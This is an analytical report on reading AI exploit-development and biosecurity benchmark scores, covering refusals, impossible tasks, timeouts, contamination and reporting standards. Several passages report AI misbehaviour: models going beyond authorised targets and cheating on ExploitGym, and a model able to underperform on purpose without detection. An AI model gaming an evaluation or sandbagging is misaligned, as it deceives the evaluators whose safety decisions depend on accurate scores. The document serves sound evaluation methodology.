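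| Model | Successes | Raw rate | Without refusals | Upper bound | If 700 are solvable | If 60–70% are solvable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 17.5% | unknown | unknown | 22.4% | 25–29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 13.4% | unknown | unknown | 17.1% | 19–22% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 6.0% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 7.7% | 9–10% |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 0.6% | 0.6–0.7% |

Leaving out the 36 refusals raises GPT-5.4's score by only 0.3 percentage points. Each model had one attempt per task, so chance alone could move that score by up to about 1.6 points either way if the whole benchmark were repeated.

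Correcting for impossible targets makes a larger difference. It raises Mythos Preview's score by at least five points, but the corrected score could be anywhere from 22% to 29% because nobody knows how many tasks are solvable.

Applying both corrections at once can subtract the same task twice, since an agent may refuse a task that was also impossible. If U tasks are impossible and B tasks are both refused and impossible, the rate on the remaining tasks is:

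k / (N − R − U + B)

The overlap between refused and impossible tasks hardly changes GPT-5.4's corrected success rate. With 198 impossible tasks, the rate is 8.1% if none of the 36 refused tasks are impossible and 7.7% if all of them are. The overlap matters far more when both groups make up a large share of the benchmark. Suppose an agent succeeds on 15 of 100 tasks and refuses 40, and 40 are impossible. If no task is in both groups, only 20 tasks remain and the rate is 75%. If the refused tasks are exactly the impossible ones, 60 remain and the rate is 25%. The evaluator can't tell from the totals which rate is right, and needs a list of tasks with the cause of each failure.

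The upper bound has the same problem, because a model could only have solved a refused task if the target was solvable. The upper bound on the success rate for solvable tasks is therefore (k + R − B) / S. With 700 solvable tasks, this is between 7.7% and 12.9% for GPT-5.4, depending on how many refused tasks have unsolvable targets.

### Choosing the solvable tasks

The easiest way to find solvable tasks is to pool all the models' successes, but this inflates the scores of the models that contributed them. In ExploitGym's two-hour runs, the seven models together solved 190 tasks, and Mythos Preview solved 157 of them (83%). But 56 of the 190 are in the pool only because Mythos Preview solved them, so it could not have failed on those.

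A fairer calculation scores each model only on tasks that at least one other model solved. According to the overlaps Wang and colleagues published, Mythos Preview solved 101 of 134 such tasks (75%), and GPT-5.5 solved 94 of 164 (57%, compared with 63% in the full pool). However, these rates come from different sets of tasks, and both sets probably contain the easier ones, because another model solved each task.

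A pool of this kind also grows as models improve. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 66% of the 239 tasks solved in all the published runs, including the six-hour ones, but only 22% of OpenAI's 700. Results from newer models show that Mythos Preview was not close to the benchmark's ceiling, although the 66% figure would have led readers to think it was.

Even 700 may be too low an estimate of the number of solvable tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes using the hardest or impossible ExploitGym tasks to test for cheating, and reports that GPT-6 Astra legitimately solved some of them. If any of the tasks it solved were among the 198 that no model had solved before, more than 700 are solvable.

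The 700 tasks also come from OpenAI's models, so they may suit a later OpenAI model better than another developer's model, which might solve some tasks outside the set. Reference exploits or solutions by human experts avoid this bias. If neither is available, an evaluator can at least use successes from models that are not part of the comparison.

### Errors that affect a comparison

Impossible targets can't change the order of two models that ran on the same tasks. Correcting for them divides each model's success count by the number of solvable tasks, S, instead of the total, N, so all scores rise by the same factor. Mythos Preview had 31% more successes than GPT-5.5, and that relative lead is the same for every value of S. The gap in percentage points does grow, from 4.1 to 5.3 if 700 tasks are solvable.

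Unsolvable tasks can distort a comparison between different sets of tasks. Mythos Preview exploited 20.6% of the userspace targets and 20.5% of the V8 targets, which makes the two groups look equally hard. If 60% of the userspace tasks and 80% of the V8 tasks were solvable, its rates on the solvable tasks would be 34% and 26%, and V8 would look harder.

The mix of tasks can also determine which model comes first. On the kernel tasks, GPT-5.5 had 22 successes and Mythos Preview had 12, but Mythos Preview led 145 to 98 on the other tasks. At those rates, GPT-5.5 would come first on a benchmark with more than about 56% kernel tasks.

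Refusals, safety filters and early stops differ between models, so they can reverse a ranking. Early stopping may be part of why Claude Opus 4.7 scored below the older Opus 4.6 on ExploitGym. The bounds rule out a reversal by refusals only if the leading model's raw rate is higher than the other model's upper bound. GPT-5.5's raw rate of 13.4% is above GPT-5.4's upper bound of 10.0%, so no assumption about GPT-5.4's refusals could put GPT-5.4 ahead. GLM-5.1 came last with four successes, but its upper bound of 27 is more than Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro achieved, so the counts alone don't prove that it belongs in last place, although it very likely does.

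Service failures can have a similar effect. Kassianik and colleagues report 76.5% on Cybench for MiniMax M3, counting six provider errors as failures: four repeated timeouts, one failed connection and one unreadable response. Without those six runs, M3 would score about 81%, higher than GPT-5.6 Luna's first score of 79.5%. But Luna's score counts ten refusals as failures, and would be 87% without them. An evaluator who corrects for only one type of failure could therefore favour either model.

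Budgets also affect some models more than others. Kassianik and colleagues replayed finished Cybench runs and counted only successes that had cost $0.80 or less. GPT-5.5's score fell from 94.0% to 91.5%, while Claude Opus 4.8's fell from 74.4% to 55.6%, nearly doubling the gap between them.

Cheating raises a score, which is most worrying on impossible targets, where every credited success must be false or come from another flaw. In OpenAI's test with the hardest ExploitGym tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in roughly half of the runs (56% in *Path to Astra* and 48% in the launch announcement two days later), while Astra never did. A benchmark that accepted any correct flag might therefore credit Sol with some tasks that Astra failed without cheating.

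The scoring rule can reverse a ranking even without deliberate cheating. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.1 captured 11 flags and Opus 4.7 captured nine, but Opus 4.7 succeeded through the intended flaw seven times and GLM-5.1 only four. Similarly, METR (2026) found that its measurement of how long a software task Sol could complete depended heavily on how the evaluators detected and treated cheating. When the rule matters this much, the safest course is to publish the score under each rule.

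### Which score answers which question

The question determines both how to run the test and what to count:

| Question | How to run it | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| What can the model do at its best? | Filters off, generous budget, suitable tools | Raw rate and upper bound |
| What will an ordinary customer get? | The product with its default filters | Raw rate, with refusals and blocks as failures |
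| What will a vetted security team get? | The team's own level of trusted access | Raw rate at that level |
| How close is the benchmark to its ceiling? | Filters off | Rate on solvable tasks |
| Which of two models builds exploits better? | The same harness and budget for both | Successes on solvable tasks that both attempted |
| How would the model do against protected software? | Standard defences on | Raw rate with defences on |

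A score that suits one question can be badly wrong for another. When filters block every run, as they did for GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym, the test can't measure the model's ability, because its success rate without filters could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Two more examples appear in the September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra, which lists ExploitGym scores of 30.4% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 28.4% for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI explains in a footnote that both scores come from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards. They therefore poorly predict how the ordinary Fable models would score, especially since Fable 5 refused every Cybench challenge.

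Astra's score of 42.4% comes from runs without production safeguards. The version OpenAI released refuses advanced security work, including creating proof-of-concept exploits. The announcement doesn't include a score for the released version, but it would presumably be close to zero. Both scores would be correct, and the difference between them would measure the effect of the safeguards.

### A low score is not evidence of safety

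Developers use capability thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs. A low score might seem to show that a model is below a threshold, but every refused task could be one that it was able to do. To conclude that a model is below a threshold T, an evaluator needs at least:

(k + R) / N < T

A raw score above the threshold does not need correcting for refusals, since refusals can only lower it. Evaluators still have to rule out other errors, such as counting cheating as success.

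OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) applies this reasoning to four tests of laboratory knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. It reports each score twice, the second time counting refusals as successes. The thresholds come from the performance of human experts.

| Test | Threshold | Raw score | Refusals as successes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% | Above either way |
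| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% | Below either way |
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% | Depends on the refusals |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% | Above either way |

The multiple-choice test has 60 questions, so the percentages correspond to 38 correct answers and 16 refusals or deliberately incomplete answers. Astra's raw score is well below the threshold. If the evaluator left out the 16 questions instead, the score would be 38 of 44, or 86%, which is also above the threshold. But on the test of published protocols, Astra would have stayed below the threshold even if it had answered every refused question correctly.

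However, the upper bound is a poor way to compare models, because a model that refuses more will have a higher upper bound even if it is no more capable than its predecessor. The system card warns of this and attributes most of the very large jumps in some of Astra's reported scores to safety training rather than new capabilities.

For tests of the most dangerous biological capabilities, OpenAI also ran a helpful-only version of the model. It scored slightly higher than the standard model at predicting which coronaviruses could enter cells (0.45 against 0.42), but lower at predicting a protein's function (0.35 against 0.40). OpenAI reports the higher result for the protein test, which is sensible for a safety decision because the helpful-only model isn't always the more capable one.

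Timeouts, like refusals, can hide ability. GPT-5.5 ran out of time on 36% of the ExploitGym tasks. If all of those runs would have succeeded with more time, its score would have been about 49% instead of 13%. This is an extreme assumption, but an evaluator who wants to rule out a danger needs a reason to reject it, such as evidence that longer runs add no successes.

The upper bound is also too low if the evaluator misses some refusals. Astra was able to underperform on purpose and avoid detection when OpenAI instructed it to. This does not show that Astra did the same in its capability tests, but a count of visible refusals would not include any runs in which it did.

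The threshold that matters most for exploitation is OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, which is defined by what a model can do rather than by a benchmark percentage. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-protected, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a general goal. ExploitGym's main setup is very different because it supplies a known flaw and turns off the standard defences.

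A benchmark failure rate can be a poor measure of a model's ability to exploit software. Astra failed 57.6% of ExploitGym's tasks, yet it was the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level. An important part of the evidence came from experts who observed Astra finding unknown flaws in a protected browser and operating system and building working attacks from them.

Its predecessor, Sol, did not reach that level. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that Sol found bugs and useful building blocks for an attack in the browsers Chromium and Firefox, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own under the conditions tested. But OpenAI warns that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way of using a model or combining it with other tools.

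### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym

OpenAI has published three ExploitGym scores for Sol. Two are in *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July launch announcement, and the third is in the September announcement of Astra.

| Published | Time limit per task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Other OpenAI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Two hours | 24.9% | GPT-5.5: 15.1% |
| July 2026 | Six hours | 33.7% | |
| September 2026 | None | 30.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 42.4% |

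The longer time limit raised Sol's July score by 8.8 points, or about 79 tasks if OpenAI used all 898. The results table in the July announcement puts Sol's six-hour score next to GPT-5.5's 15.1%, which the text describes as a two-hour score. In the table, Sol appears to have solved 2.2 times as many tasks as GPT-5.5, but with equal time it solved about 1.6 times as many.

September's lower score is harder to explain, because removing a time limit should not reduce the number of successes. OpenAI says only that both models are fast enough for the limit to have little effect. The drop could be due to chance, but two runs of an unchanged model would differ by this much at most about 12% of the time.

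The model may have changed. The system card says that scores for older models may come from later versions and may differ from the values at launch. The safeguards may also have differed, since OpenAI describes them as "reduced" in July and refers to runs without production safeguards in September. OpenAI may also have scored the runs more strictly after its agents cheated on ExploitGym in July, but the announcement doesn't mention such a change.

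Astra's lead over Sol is 12.1 points with the September score and 8.7 points with July's six-hour score. The September comparison is better because OpenAI appears to have tested both models the same way. Still, the 3.4-point difference between the two leads shows that a published score can change by several points without a new model.

OpenAI's scores are also hard to compare with those of Wang and colleagues. In two-hour runs, GPT-5.5 scored 15.1% for OpenAI and 13.4% for Wang and colleagues, a difference that could be due to chance. But OpenAI used an internal service that responds faster than the public one, so its models could do more work in two hours. It then adjusted the run times it reported to match the public service's speed, which put some of them over the two-hour limit.

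The September announcement also reports the highest scores at any effort setting. If OpenAI tried several settings and kept the best result, luck would raise the score slightly. The announcement doesn't state how many tasks or attempts the ExploitGym scores are based on, or whether a success had to use the intended flaw.

If OpenAI ran all 898 tasks once and counted only successes on solvable targets, Astra solved about 381. The table shows what this would mean under different estimates of the solvable share.

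| Solvable tasks | Astra's rate on solvable tasks | Sol's rate on solvable tasks | Share of Astra's failures on solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71% | 51% | 31% |
| 70% | 61% | 43% | 48% |
| 700 tasks (78%) | 54% | 39% | 62% |

So between about a third and three-fifths of Astra's failures would be on exploitable targets. If 60% of the tasks are solvable, the benchmark has less than 18 points of room for improvement, and a model that solved every solvable task would still fail 40%. Progress would appear to slow as models approached that limit, even if they kept improving.

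Claude Fable 5.1 scored 30.4% and Sol scored 30.3%, but the test conditions may have differed. OpenAI mentions removing the six-hour limit only for Astra and Sol. The announcement doesn't make clear what time limit the Claude runs had, or whether Claude Opus 5, which scored 22.0%, ran with fewer safeguards.

### From 100% to 39% on browser flaws

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, Lee and Brumley's benchmark of 41 V8 flaws, while Sol scored 78.5%. If OpenAI used the full set and the original checks, Astra's score shows that all 41 flaws allow a full exploit, which results from weaker models had left uncertain. S therefore equals N, and the highest achievable score is 100%.

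However, a perfect score on public flaws may partly reflect memorization. OpenAI was concerned that the models had seen old vulnerabilities in training, so it built a new version of the benchmark with 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0% on it.

Another security benchmark shows evidence of this kind of contamination. Kassianik and colleagues gave models the questions from BOTS v1, a public test of investigating past attacks, without any tools or access to the logs. Sol earned 50.5% of the points, GPT-5.5 earned 54.9%, and Luna earned 13.1%. Some of those points could come from good guesses. But the scores differ so much between models that memory could change a ranking, and subtracting the same amount from every score would not correct for it.

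Several things besides memory could explain Astra's drop from 100% to 39.0%. The new flaws may be harder, and the new test also requires attacks on official Chrome releases for Linux. OpenAI adds that some of the flaws may not allow code execution under the test's conditions. If five of the 20 didn't, the highest possible score would be 75%, and Astra's success rate on the other 15 would be 52%.

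Sol's two scores are even less comparable. The original ExploitBench gives partial credit for intermediate steps, while the new test appears to count only code execution. Sol may therefore have earned much of its 78.5% on flaws it never fully exploited. Partial credit can't explain Astra's drop, because Astra must have completed every step to get its perfect score.

Sol scored 5.5% on the new test, which makes Astra look seven times as good. OpenAI calls Sol's score an artifact of a 300-turn limit. When Sol hit fewer limits, it scored 11.5% at similar settings, and the ratio of Astra's score to Sol's fell to about 3.4. The turn limit may have affected Astra less because it uses far fewer tokens, but there is no matching score for Astra with a looser limit.

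It is also unclear how many of the 20 flaws Astra exploited. A score of 39.0% would be 7.8 flaws, so OpenAI must have averaged several runs or given partial credit. All three scores correspond to whole numbers of successes in 200 runs (78, 11 and 23), so OpenAI may have done ten runs per flaw, or five per flaw on each of two targets, but this is a guess. With ten runs per flaw, 78 successes could mean that Astra exploited eight flaws nearly every time or all 20 some of the time, a difference that would matter to a security team.

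In the same evaluation, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. The task was to exploit the specified vulnerability, so whether those runs count as successes might depend on how much they relied on it. With so few tasks, that decision could noticeably affect the score.

An outside evaluation provides more of the necessary counts. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on FrontierCyber, a test against current software and hardware, while Sol solved 34. The raw rates are therefore 38% and 15%. Irregular also divides the challenges by predicted difficulty:

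| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. Either the predictions of difficulty were poor or some groups were too small for reliable percentages. Irregular doesn't give the group sizes, so readers can't tell which. Some challenges may also be impossible, since the evaluators planted no flaws and defined no route to success. Both models scored zero at the elite level, which could mean the challenges were too hard for these models or impossible for anyone.

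For another of its tests, Irregular reports that Astra had an average success rate of 59% and solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. Both figures are needed to show that Astra can solve nearly all the scenarios but often fails at them.

### Counts that a benchmark report should include

A report should give readers enough information to calculate every score in this section for themselves:

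- the number of tasks, the version of the benchmark, and any tasks that the evaluators excluded, with reasons
- the number of attempts per task, and whether the score is an average, the best attempt or the best of several settings
- the model version, the dates of the runs, the harness and the state of the safety filters
- the limits on time, turns, tokens and cost, and how many runs reached each limit
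- flags captured, successes through the intended flaw, and successes that the evaluators rejected as cheating
- trained refusals, filter blocks and requests diverted to another model, counted separately, with the method used to detect them
- environment faults and service errors, and whether the evaluators repeated those runs
- early stops, including how many ended with a verdict that the target was unexploitable
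- tasks known to be solvable, tasks known to be impossible and tasks whose status is unknown, with the evidence for each
- failures whose cause the evaluators could not determine

The best way to report these categories is a table with one row per run that lists the task, the outcome and every cause the evaluators found. Totals for each category are not enough, because one run can belong to several. With the table, readers could remove refused and impossible tasks without counting any task twice, and compare two models on only the tasks that both attempted. If publishing task names would help attackers or spoil the benchmark, evaluators can replace them with code numbers, as long as each task keeps the same number for every model.
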